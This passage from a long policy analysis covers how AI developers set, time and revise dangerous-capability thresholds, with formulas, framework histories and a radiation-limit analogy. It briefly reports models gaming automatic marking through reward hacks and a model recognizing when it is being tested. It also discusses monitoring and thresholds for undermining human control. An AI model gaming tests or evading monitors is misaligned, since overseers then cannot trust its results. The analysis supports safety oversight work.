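METR has also tried a measure that includes the budget. Its "expenditure horizon" is the amount of spending at which a person and a model would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Six models started from the same record in the contest, and each could spend up to $10,000 per run. METR put the human cost at about $2,500 for each 1% gained. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the estimated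 horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. A result in percent and dollars is less prone to saturation than a pass mark. But METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and one contest is weak evidence about other skills.

When automatic marking no longer works, people have to judge the models' output. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So human judges can still find weaknesses in models that are close to the limit of what automatic tests can measure.

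But judges' standards can also drift. Someone who reads excellent work from models every day may mark an average piece lower than they would have a year earlier. Evaluators can check for this by applying the anchor method to the judges, mixing in unlabelled work from older models and seeing whether it gets the same marks as before.

Staff opinion is a poorer guide than test scores. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, The Indian Express reports, while the company's measured progress had roughly doubled. Both can be true, because writing code faster doesn't speed up every part of research. But a threshold based on staff opinion would have given a very different answer from one based on test scores.

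### Cheap tests before costly ones

Developers can't run a human trial on every version of every model. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 would have taken almost 24,000 hours of participants' time if everyone had attended every session. METR's main test involves about 1,000 runs, which in theory take a day. In practice, they take at least one to two weeks, because systems break, tasks need repair, and people have to check for reward hacks, in which a model satisfies the automatic marking without doing the task. Even so, METR doesn't cover every notable model. After its May update, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still had no published horizon.

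A developer can save money by screening all models with cheap automated tests and running costly human trials only on those that look dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer produces 100 versions a year, five of them dangerous. The automated screen flags 90% of the dangerous versions and 20% of the harmless ones, about 24 in total. The human trial then detects 80% of the dangerous versions that reach it. If the two kinds of error are independent, the developer runs 76 fewer trials but catches only 72% of the dangerous versions, compared with 80% if every version went through the trial.

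It can recover some of this loss by lowering the screen's cut score, though this requires more trials. It should also send a few randomly chosen versions that passed the screen on to the later stages, because it has no other way to learn how many dangerous versions the screen misses.

Each stage of testing misses something different. Written questions don't test practical skill, and automated tasks leave out work that a program can't mark. Experts who probe a model by hand can follow up surprising behaviour, but they make few attempts, so their failure to find a dangerous capability is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. A human trial most closely resembles the real threat, but it can be too small or too slow.

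Once a screen is saturated, meaning that every new model fails it, it no longer saves the developer any human trials. The developer then has to run the expensive trial on every model, find a harder screen, or treat every model as dangerous, as Anthropic did with biology in 2025. To use a harder screen, a developer would need results from both the new screen and a human trial for a few models, to learn which screen scores correspond to real help in the trial.

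### Perplexity as a shared measure

The limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text without testing it on tasks. A model that narrows each token down to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10. Lower is better, and perfect prediction would give 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which would be 0 for perfect prediction.

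OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Jakub Pachocki, gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know which. He wants no developer to cross the first limit until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he has not proposed a first limit or a date.

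Perplexity has several advantages for comparing successive models. Every model predicts the same text, so evaluators don't have to equate one test with another. They also don't need to elicit a good performance, and there is no fixed set of problems for models to finish. Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit accounts for more efficient training. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, counted this in its favour in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

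Comparing developers is harder because companies divide text into tokens differently, and this alone can change the score. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, with a total error of 250 units. One divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, so they score 1.0 and 1.25 per token. Dividing by characters instead gives both 0.25. Zvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's own figures may not correct for the new tokenizer it adopted with GPT-4o.

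Scores also depend on the text used. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which outsiders can't normally obtain. Microsoft has shown that another developer can use the same test. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's data, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026), a report in Japanese. Microsoft's AI chief still warns that companies' scores are not directly comparable. A common limit could be based on a secret collection of text, held by an independent body that measures every model on it.

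Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. An improvement from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.60, but about a sixth if it were 0.30. Equal improvements in perplexity therefore may not mean equal increases in ability or danger.

A more serious weakness is that perplexity leaves out what developers do after the initial training. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same, though they are nearly three years apart. By the estimates Lee cites, the time horizon rose roughly 90-fold over that period, from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level would have allowed almost all of that progress. A developer near an agreed limit could likewise stop improving its base model and work on reasoning and tools instead.

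OpenAI wants to use perplexity "alongside other evaluations". Those other evaluations will have to provide most of the evidence about any particular danger. Specific abilities do tend to come with general ability, as Pachocki's examples from cybersecurity and mathematics suggest. But Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and nobody can set a limit that matches an acceptable risk of, say, biological attack without knowing the score at which the relevant ability appears.

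Average scores can hide large differences between tasks. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code to run finished models. The Epoch index has the same limitation, since two models with equal overall scores can differ greatly in biology. These differences are larger for specialised models. GPT-6 Cyber is far more useful to an attacker than a general model of similar overall ability, and a small model trained on biological data might be bad at predicting OpenAI's code but still help somebody design a pathogen.

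A general measure is best used to decide when to test. A sharp fall in perplexity or a jump in an index would be a good reason to run the full set of biology and cyber tests early, including tests for abilities that no earlier model had. A score that has barely moved would not be a good reason to skip the tests, because under that rule GPT-5.2 could have been released without them.

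## Safety margins and the timing of tests

A test result describes one model on one date. Months can pass before evaluators repeat the full set of tests, and in that time the developer may train the model further, give it better tools and start on its successor. If the developer waits for a result above the capability threshold before it acts, it may already have been using a dangerous model for some time, and the safeguards it needs may take months to build.

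Tests also tend to understate what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its main set of cyber tasks to keep results comparable over time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, models attempting longer simulated attacks would probably keep improving past 100 million tokens. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's latest safety documents, reports that Argon recognizes tests much more often than earlier Google models did, though the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results.

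Some developers set an alert threshold below the critical level. When a model reaches it, they test the model more closely or prepare safeguards. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the critical level and within a certain margin of it. Evaluators need easier tasks for this, because a model that fails every task at the critical level could be just below that level or far below it.

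### Where to put the alert

Suppose a measured ability, such as a model's time horizon, doubles every *d* months. An ability of *c* today will have grown to *c* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. If it must not pass the threshold in that time, the highest safe value today is

alert level = threshold / 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *t* is the time between tests plus the time needed to prepare safeguards. Both count because a model that scores just below the alert threshold today may cross it tomorrow, and the developer won't find out and start preparing safeguards until the next test.

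| Time between tests | Preparation | Doubling time | Alert, as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 8 months | 59% |
| 6 months | None | 4 months | 35% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 4 months | 21% |
| 6 months | 24 months | 4 months | 0.6% |

If the threshold is a time horizon of 20 hours, the alert is at about four hours in the third row and under seven minutes in the last. So a developer following the formula would in effect have to start at once on a safeguard that takes two years to build. The same applied to Anthropic's old requirement to protect its models against theft by states, since the company expected that work to take years.

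Testing more often allows a higher alert. With monthly tests and three months of preparation, *t* falls to four months and the alert rises to 50%. Slow tests lower the alert, because the developer has to add the time they take to *t*. A human trial that takes three months to give a result reduces the alert in the third row to 12.5%.

The developer can also allow for tests that understate ability. If the true value could be up to *u* times the measured one, the developer should divide the alert level by *u* as well. With *u* = 3, an alert level of 21% drops to 7%. On a scale where progress adds points instead of doubling the score, such as the Epoch index, the developer would subtract the expected gain from the threshold.

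### What the measured doubling times imply

The next table applies the formula to published doubling times, assuming six months between tests and three months of preparation. It includes AISI's estimates and one by the firm Lyptus Research, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated the last row from METR's results.

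| Measurement | Doubling time | Alert level |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 46% |
| AISI, cyber tasks, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 27% |
| Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 33% |
| METR, software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 23% |

In three months, new data changed AISI's estimate enough to lower the alert from 46% of the threshold to 27%. The later figure doesn't depend on any single model. When AISI left out each model in turn, it got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would put the alert between 22% and 29%. But this range doesn't cover every source of error. Only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more, and AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

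The larger uncertainty is whether the trend still holds. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested after making its February estimate, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI can't yet tell whether these results are an isolated break from the trend or the start of faster growth. A developer that takes the risk seriously should plan for the shorter doubling time, because if that estimate is wrong, the developer will only have prepared a few months early.

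A margin can also shrink when an ability improves faster than expected, even if the framework stays the same. Suppose a developer in 2023 expected an ability to double every eight months and set its alert at 46% of the threshold, which would give it nine months' warning. If the ability now doubles every 4.7 months, a model just under the alert reaches the threshold in a little over five months. With tests every six months, the model would already be over the threshold at its next test, leaving the developer no time to prepare.

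This is a form of threshold drift, because the chance that a dangerous model goes without safeguards has risen without anyone deciding to accept the increase. A developer could prevent the drift by publishing the warning time it wants, in months, and recalculating the alert whenever it updates its estimate of the doubling time.

### When progress jumps

The formula assumes steady growth. An alert at 35% of the threshold leaves room for ability to grow 2.8-fold before the next test. If a new model is four times as capable as the last one, test results can jump from 30% of the threshold to 120%, with none falling between the alert level and the threshold.

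Capabilities can jump between versions of the same model. AISI had already tested Claude Mythos Preview when it received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in development. The newer version completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. A developer that tested only the earlier version would have missed this improvement.

Shah and colleagues expect no large jumps in capability while computing power and research effort grow gradually, but they deliberately assume nothing about the speed of progress in calendar time. On their view, a developer should space its tests by inputs, for example by testing each time training compute has grown by a fixed multiple. If research sped up, the tests would then automatically become more frequent. But a compute schedule doesn't account for improvements from better tools and prompting, so the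 early frameworks also scheduled tests by calendar time.

### How the frameworks set their margins

Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after the initial training. It also set a safety buffer so that training could safely continue during testing. The tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the threshold.

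How long that buffer would last depends on how fast effective compute grows, which the company later estimated at about 35-fold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes 4.7 months and a sixfold increase takes six months. If a model came just short of the warning point in one test and compute alone set the testing schedule, the developer would have about six weeks between the next test and the threshold, enough time to finish safeguards already under way but not to design new ones.

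In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the calendar interval between tests from three months to six. If ability doubles every four months, that change alone should have lowered the alert level from 59% of the threshold to 35%. Anthropic instead replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts of how much test results might improve before the next round. A good forecast can work better than a fixed buffer because it accounts for recent progress, but outsiders can't check an informal one. Since February 2026 the policy's regular schedule has been based on its Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months.

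Google's framework changed in a similar way. The first version, from May 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, from February 2025, stated an intention to test the company's most powerful models "regularly". Version 3.1, from April 2026, requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first release outside the company. For later versions of the same model, Google runs lighter checks after each completed round of further training. It repeats the full assessment if the model's abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for its safety.

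For each of its main thresholds, called critical capability levels, Google also defines an alert threshold, meant to flag that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. In the tests for this, called early warning evaluations, Google gives the model tools and extra computation to approximate the systems people are likely to build with it. Google does not publish its alert thresholds. It says it may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". That is the right response to a shorter doubling time, but Google does not commit to either step.

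When a model reaches an alert, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, usually to apply safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert. The formula gives a way to judge such a move. Raising an alert from 35% to 59% of the threshold preserves the warning time if the doubling time has lengthened from four months to eight, or if Google now tests every three months instead of every six, but shortens it if neither has happened.

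Early warning matters most for Google's threshold on accelerated AI research. A model reaches this threshold when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" so much that progress is substantially faster than in the past. Google can confirm this only after the acceleration has begun, so it can prepare beforehand only if it gets an early warning. To judge how close a model is to the threshold, Google may use information about its own research progress as well as formal tests, because it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does.

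The European Code of Practice asks developers to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. Turning the formula around gives such an estimate:

months until the threshold = *d* × log2(threshold / current ability)

A model at 35% of the threshold has 1.5 doublings to go. It would reach the threshold in six to eight months with AISI's doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months, or in a year with the November 2025 estimate. A dated forecast is useful because anyone can later compare it with what happened. The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, improvements after the assessment and the failure of safeguards, but leaves the size of the margin to the developer.

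### What followed two of Google's warnings

In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. This is how an alert should work, because customers could keep using the model while the company prepared for a more dangerous one.

More than a year later, in October 2026, Google published its findings on Gemini 4 Argon. As Zvi quotes them, the company could not rule out that Argon without safeguards was "approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information. Google DeepMind (2025) had sharpened its definitions of those levels in the meantime, so the two findings aren't directly comparable, and the long gap between them doesn't necessarily mean that the 2025 alert came too early.

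Google added safeguards, including a system for monitoring agents, before it published the findings. It also released the model, Argon, in stages. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that only trusted cyber defenders could use it at first. A staged release gives a developer extra time to watch how a small group uses the model and improve the filters before everyone gets access.

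The time between models has become very short. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Google announced a stronger successor to Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon, two weeks after making Argon widely available. On one cyber benchmark, Carbon scored 71% and Argon 68%. If ability doubles every four months, two weeks of progress would increase it by only about 8%. But developers can work on two models at once, so release dates are a poor guide to how much the models differ in ability. Google says that Carbon builds on the same safeguards as Argon. That saves preparation time, provided the company checks that the safeguards still hold for a more capable model.

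### Treating a threshold as crossed unless tests rule it out

An alert prompts the developer to prepare safeguards. Under a stronger rule, the developer must apply them as soon as it can no longer show that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one trial of planning how to acquire a biological weapon, participants who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, as it had done for its earlier models, though it did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed it. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without the stronger safeguards, so the rule did not require them for every new model.

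OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer. The company treated it as High for biological and chemical weapons, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It applied the same precaution to GPT-5 in August.

The rule protects people when tests are poor or slow. For example, the results of the mid-2025 laboratory trial appeared only in 2026. If the rule had not existed, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to release their models without stronger safeguards and wait months for evidence that turned out to be inconclusive.

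The rule also requires safeguards earlier, and how much earlier depends on the quality of the tests. If a model's true ability could be three times the measured value, the developer has to act when the measured value reaches a third of the threshold. If measured ability doubles every four months, that is a little over six months before it would reach the threshold. If the true value could be ten times the measured one, the developer has to act about 13 months before. Customers then have requests blocked for longer, and staff maintain filters that may not yet be needed.

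This rule gives developers good reason to pay for better tests, since more precise results let them release more models without extra safeguards. It also gives them a reason to abandon it, as Anthropic did for automated research in version 3.0, when it could barely rule out a crossing. The pressure to abandon the rule is greatest when the safeguards aren't ready. A developer that follows it should therefore count its preparation time back from when it expects to become unable to rule out a crossing. In the earlier example with *u* = 3, that puts the alert at 7% of the threshold rather than 21%.

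Once a developer has applied the same threshold label to several models in a row, outsiders can't tell from the label whether the latest model has the dangerous ability or the developer just lacks a test that could rule it out. The developer has little reason to find out, because the safeguards are already in place. Google's finding on Argon says that, besides the two critical levels, Google could not rule out that the model was approaching the tracked level for stealth. That level is itself defined by uncertainty, since a model reaches it when Google "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control.

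Safeguards work just as well when a label doesn't show whether the developer has demonstrated the ability, has failed to rule it out, or expects it soon. The main loss is information, which matters when governments or rivals base decisions on the announcement and when the developer sets its next threshold. Developers could avoid most of this loss by reporting which of the three applies. OpenAI came close to this with Astra, which it described in August as possibly Critical and in September as Critical.

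Zvi sees a wider trend towards holistic assessments, in which a developer runs many tests and then judges the results as a whole. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to appear safe. The precautionary rule limits that discretion somewhat because doubt counts against release, but the developer still decides how much doubt is enough to prevent one.

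### Use inside the company

A test timed for release can come too late, because staff often use a model for months before customers do. When Google announced Argon, its engineers were already using it for daily work such as debugging, moving large codebases and designing algorithms, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. In an early demonstration, a team of Argon agents found changes that freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory across Google's data centres.

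A test before release is usually early enough to address misuse by outsiders, as long as nobody steals the model. The danger from a model that might sabotage its developer's work or speed up AI research starts with internal use. Google's framework requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, but for the risks of automated research and loss of control it also covers "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research or building the company's own security systems. Google must judge the residual risk acceptable before it uses a model that has reached the relevant level in these ways.

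It is difficult to know in time that the model has reached that level. Google says it assesses risks throughout development as appropriate, but its only firm deadline for the full assessment is external release. If engineers start using a model three months before that assessment, those three months must be included in *t*. With six months between tests and three months of preparation, this raises *t* from nine months to twelve. For a doubling time of four months, the alert level then falls from 21% of the threshold to 12.5%.

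The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers internal research. Google had automated some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the process as a whole. A developer could require such an assessment before giving a new model access to internal code and computing clusters, and repeat it when the model gets wider permissions. Testing has risks too, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so the developer needs basic containment and monitoring before the first test of a dangerous ability.

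## Rules for changing a threshold

Developers will keep revising thresholds because tests saturate, forecasts fail, and attackers and defenders change their methods. Karnofsky (2024) defended this practice in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, shortly before he joined Anthropic full-time. He called early frameworks "a sort of minimum viable product", which a company tries out and keeps improving. Mature industries such as nuclear power assess risk more rigorously, but he thought AI could easily take decades to reach that stage through research alone. He suggested that critics look less at missing rigour and more at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them.

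The number of revisions is a poor guide to whether a company is recalibrating its thresholds or letting them drift. Anthropic published five versions of its policy in 2026, and several of the changes could be either. A company could make its changes easier to judge by deciding in advance how it will make them.

### What a revision procedure can contain

A developer can start by naming the events that will lead it to reconsider a threshold, such as a saturated test or a new estimate of how many people attempt attacks. Without such a list, it may look for flaws in a threshold only when the threshold constrains it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe any criteria that trigger updates to their frameworks. The European Code of Practice gives examples of such triggers, including serious incidents and safeguards that have become much less effective. These examples are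 mostly reasons for stricter rules, so a developer that also wants to be able to loosen a threshold should say what evidence would justify that.

After a trigger occurs, the developer writes down which link of the threshold it wants to change, what it has learned, and how the change follows from what it learned. This makes it harder to accept more risk while calling the change a clarification. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reasons for some changes. Anthropic argued at length for narrowing its protection against insiders, but gave no reason for dropping nuclear weapons from its thresholds.

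The developer should also judge its current model under both the old and the new wording, and publish both results. Otherwise a new definition can change whether a model crosses the threshold without anyone outside the company noticing. METR did something similar when it re-estimated the time horizons of earlier models on its enlarged task collection. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework requires such a comparison. If Anthropic had published one when it rewrote its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, readers would know whether any of its models had crossed only one version. Where details would help an attacker, a developer could report only "above", "below" or "uncertain" for each wording.

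A freeze would stop a developer from loosening a threshold while any of its models is near that threshold, including models that only its staff use. "Near" could mean above the alert threshold. The freeze would guard against staff choosing the wording with a particular product in mind, but they could still tighten the threshold. No major developer appears to have adopted a freeze, and Google's framework even allows the company to move an alert threshold that a model has already reached. If METR's reviewers are right about Anthropic's mid-July models, a freeze might have blocked the company's July change to its threshold for automated research.

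The rules should also say how to treat uncertain evidence, or a developer can always read it in favour of release. One solution is to use the best estimate when tightening a threshold and the cautious end of the range of estimates when loosening it. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals applies a similar principle to safeguards, requiring rigorous confirmation before the company lowers its safeguards but not before it raises them.

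Someone without a stake in the release should review any change to a threshold. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that outside bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The same bodies could review changes to the threshold. Anthropic already consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust on policy changes. Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring third-party audits, according to Zvi's *AI #170*. But an auditor may confirm that a developer followed its framework without judging whether a change to that framework was justified.

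A public changelog helps readers notice a series of small changes. Anthropic keeps one, but it leaves out some important changes. OpenAI's list of changes for April 2025 omitted the new cyber wording. Each entry would be more useful if it also compared the current threshold with the first version.

The last part is an expiry date. A loosened threshold returns to its old value after a fixed period unless the developer renews the change with new evidence. This keeps a temporary exception from becoming permanent and makes the developer check whether the reason for loosening the threshold still holds. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets such a date for its thresholds.

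### One revision from start to finish

The invented developer from the first section accepts an added risk of 1 in 10,000 per year and assumes ten attempted attacks a year. The numbers below are invented too. For *n* attempts a year, its model may multiply a novice's chance of success by at most

1 + 100/*n*

At ten attempts a year, the threshold is 11-fold. A study of police records then finds only 50 attempts in ten years, or five a year, so the developer proposes raising the threshold to 21-fold.

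| Part of the procedure | What happens | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The framework lists new data on attempted attacks as a reason to revise | 21-fold proposed |
| Written reason | The developer publishes the study and the formula; the accepted risk stays the same | 21-fold |
| Both wordings | Its strongest model multiplies the chance by four, below the old and the new threshold | 21-fold |
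| Freeze | The alert threshold is 5.5-fold, so no model is near the line | 21-fold |
| Burden of proof | At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 6.3 attempts a year | 16-fold |
| Outside review | Reviewers find ten attempts that the study missed, so the rate could be as high as 7.4 | 14-fold |
| Changelog | The entry gives both thresholds, the evidence and the direction of the change | 14-fold |
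| Expiry | The threshold returns to elevenfold after two years unless new records support it | 14-fold for two years |

The developer gets a higher threshold, but a much smaller increase than it asked for. If the true rate is six attempts a year, a model just below 21-fold would have added 0.00012 to the yearly risk, a fifth more than the developer accepts. A model just below 14-fold adds about 0.00008, which is within the limit.

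Now suppose the same study appears a year later, when an internal model has already reached ninefold. That is above the alert threshold, so the freeze applies and the threshold stays at elevenfold. The next version reaches 13-fold, and the developer must delay its release several months to build filters. With six attempts a year, this model would have added only 0.000072 without any filters, so the freeze blocked a justified change. The developer loses sales, and biologists wait for a useful tool that then refuses some of their harmless requests.

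The freeze can still be worth having, because nobody knew at the time that this proposal was justified. Suppose developers make ten such proposals while a model is near the line, and three are justified. Blocking all ten causes three needless delays and prevents seven mistaken changes. This is worthwhile if a mistake does more than three sevenths as much harm as a delay. That is almost certainly true of thresholds for weapons that could kill thousands of people, but perhaps not of a threshold where the worst outcome is a few hours of lost service.

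Reviewers could limit the drawbacks of changing a threshold by exempting a single model instead. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model, exceptionally, doesn't pose systemic risk. The exemption doesn't extend to the model's successors. If reviewers granted every request, though, they would in practice be changing the threshold.

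The freeze also gives a developer a reason not to find out how capable its internal models are. The freeze should therefore apply whenever a scheduled test is overdue, as well as when a model has reached the alert.

### How radiation limits changed

Limits on radiation at work have been under revision for about 90 years. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent scientific body, recommends them, and governments decide whether to put them into law. In 1934 its predecessor recommended a daily limit equivalent to roughly 500 millisieverts (mSv) a year. The millisievert is a unit of dose weighted for the harm that radiation does to the body. By 1977 the limit was 50 mSv a year, and in 1990 the ICRP lowered it to 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 in any one year.

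The 1990 revision is a good example of recalibration. Much of the evidence came from survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan. Researchers had followed them for longer and recalculated the doses they had received. The ICRP's estimate of a worker's risk of fatal cancer rose from about 1.25% per sievert to 4%. To keep the yearly risk at the limit constant, the ICRP would have had to lower the limit to

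50 × 1.25 / 4 ≈ 16 mSv

It chose a slightly higher average and published the lifetime risk under several possible limits, so readers could see what the choice implied. Few readers of an AI framework can tell how much risk its thresholds allow, because developers rarely state the risk they accept.

Putting the new limit into law took much longer. Britain's radiation protection board advised employers to aim for 15 mSv as early as 1987. The European Union adopted the ICRP's limit in 1996 and gave its members until 2000 to apply it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered lowering its own limit of 50 mSv but dropped the idea in 2016. AI developers could not take ten years to revise a threshold, because some AI abilities double in four or five months. This supports Karnofsky's case for early rules that companies improve as they go.

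American nuclear licensing also places a burden of proof on the regulator. Under the "backfit" rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can generally impose a new requirement on an existing plant only if the requirement substantially increases protection and the benefit justifies the cost. Exceptions include measures needed for adequate protection. The rule protects owners who built a plant under earlier requirements. AI developers might ask for similar protection when a regulator tightens a threshold that their released models already exceed. They have a weaker case because they replace their models far more often than utilities replace reactors.

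On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japan's government raised the radiation limit for emergency workers from 100 mSv to 250 mSv. Six workers exceeded even the higher limit, which the government withdrew for nearly all workers that December. A strict freeze on limits would have blocked the increase, but keeping workers away from the damaged reactors might have put many more people at risk. Japan has since written a 250 mSv limit for such emergencies into its permanent rules, so officials won't have to choose the number during the next accident. An AI framework could likewise specify in advance which emergencies justify an exception, how large it may be and when it ends.

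### What the law requires

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have set rules for changing both the compute thresholds in their laws and the thresholds that developers write for their own models.

| Text | What can change | Who decides | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The 10^25 FLOP threshold | The European Commission | Parliament and member states' governments have three months to object, or six if they extend the period |
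| EU Code of Practice | A developer's framework | The developer | A changelog that explains how and why; the update goes to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
| California's SB 53 | A developer's framework | The developer | It publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change |
| California's SB 53 | The definition of a frontier model, including 10^26 FLOP | The state legislature | The Department of Technology recommends updates every year |
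| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | A developer's framework | The developer | Much the same as in California |

The European Commission can change its compute threshold by a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. The AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware may be a reason to raise it. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from the member states. Its power to adopt these acts lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the member states' governments object.

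As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used the power. It has less need to because it can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if the model's abilities or impact are comparable.

California's Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. The legislature would have to amend the law for them to take effect. This protects the definition from a quick change under industry pressure, but it could leave an outdated threshold in force for years.

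The Code and SB 53, which cover developers' own frameworks, contain only parts of the procedure above. Both require a written reason and a review at least once a year, but neither requires a freeze, a heavier burden of proof for loosening, or results under both wordings. SB 53 also allows developers to publish the justification up to 30 days after the change, by which time they may have released the model that benefited from it. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation for breaches such as failing to publish, but the law sets no standard for how good the justification must be.

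New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet changed a threshold under it. The act creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. If that office compares successive versions of developers' frameworks and comments on them, New York could have stronger outside review than California, even though the two states' rules for developers are nearly the same.

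Developers can also keep the thresholds they care about most out of the document that the law covers. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as evidence that companies will, if necessary, make one submission for the law and another "for real". OpenAI also has separate documents. Having both can be reasonable, since a law and a voluntary policy may cover different risks. But if the duty to justify changes applies only to the compliance document, a developer can change the other one without giving a justification. Lawmakers could prevent this by extending the duty to every document in which a developer publicly commits to a safety threshold.

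### The proposals of November 2026

Two of the leading developers called for shared thresholds in late November. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did so first, in his 22 November essay on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that he wants developers to promise not to cross common limits until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He fears that AI could bring fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that monitoring would not keep up.

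He also wants the standard to specify "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. One possible milestone, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), is a successor to the programs that monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Setting the limit and the condition for exceeding it at the same time would improve on OpenAI's framework, under which Astra reached Critical before the company had specified a general standard for that level.

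OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the essay. In Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, he calls on developers to agree on how to evaluate such models and to look for flaws in the safety cases for them by the time the models are first used.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a broader version. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which could loosen as human abilities and confidence in safety techniques grow. They would limit even well-behaved systems because an AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (Mint, *‘People must remain in control of future’*). Developers would also have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The condition for passing the first would concern whether people can still monitor the models,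 because OpenAI has found this harder as its models improve.

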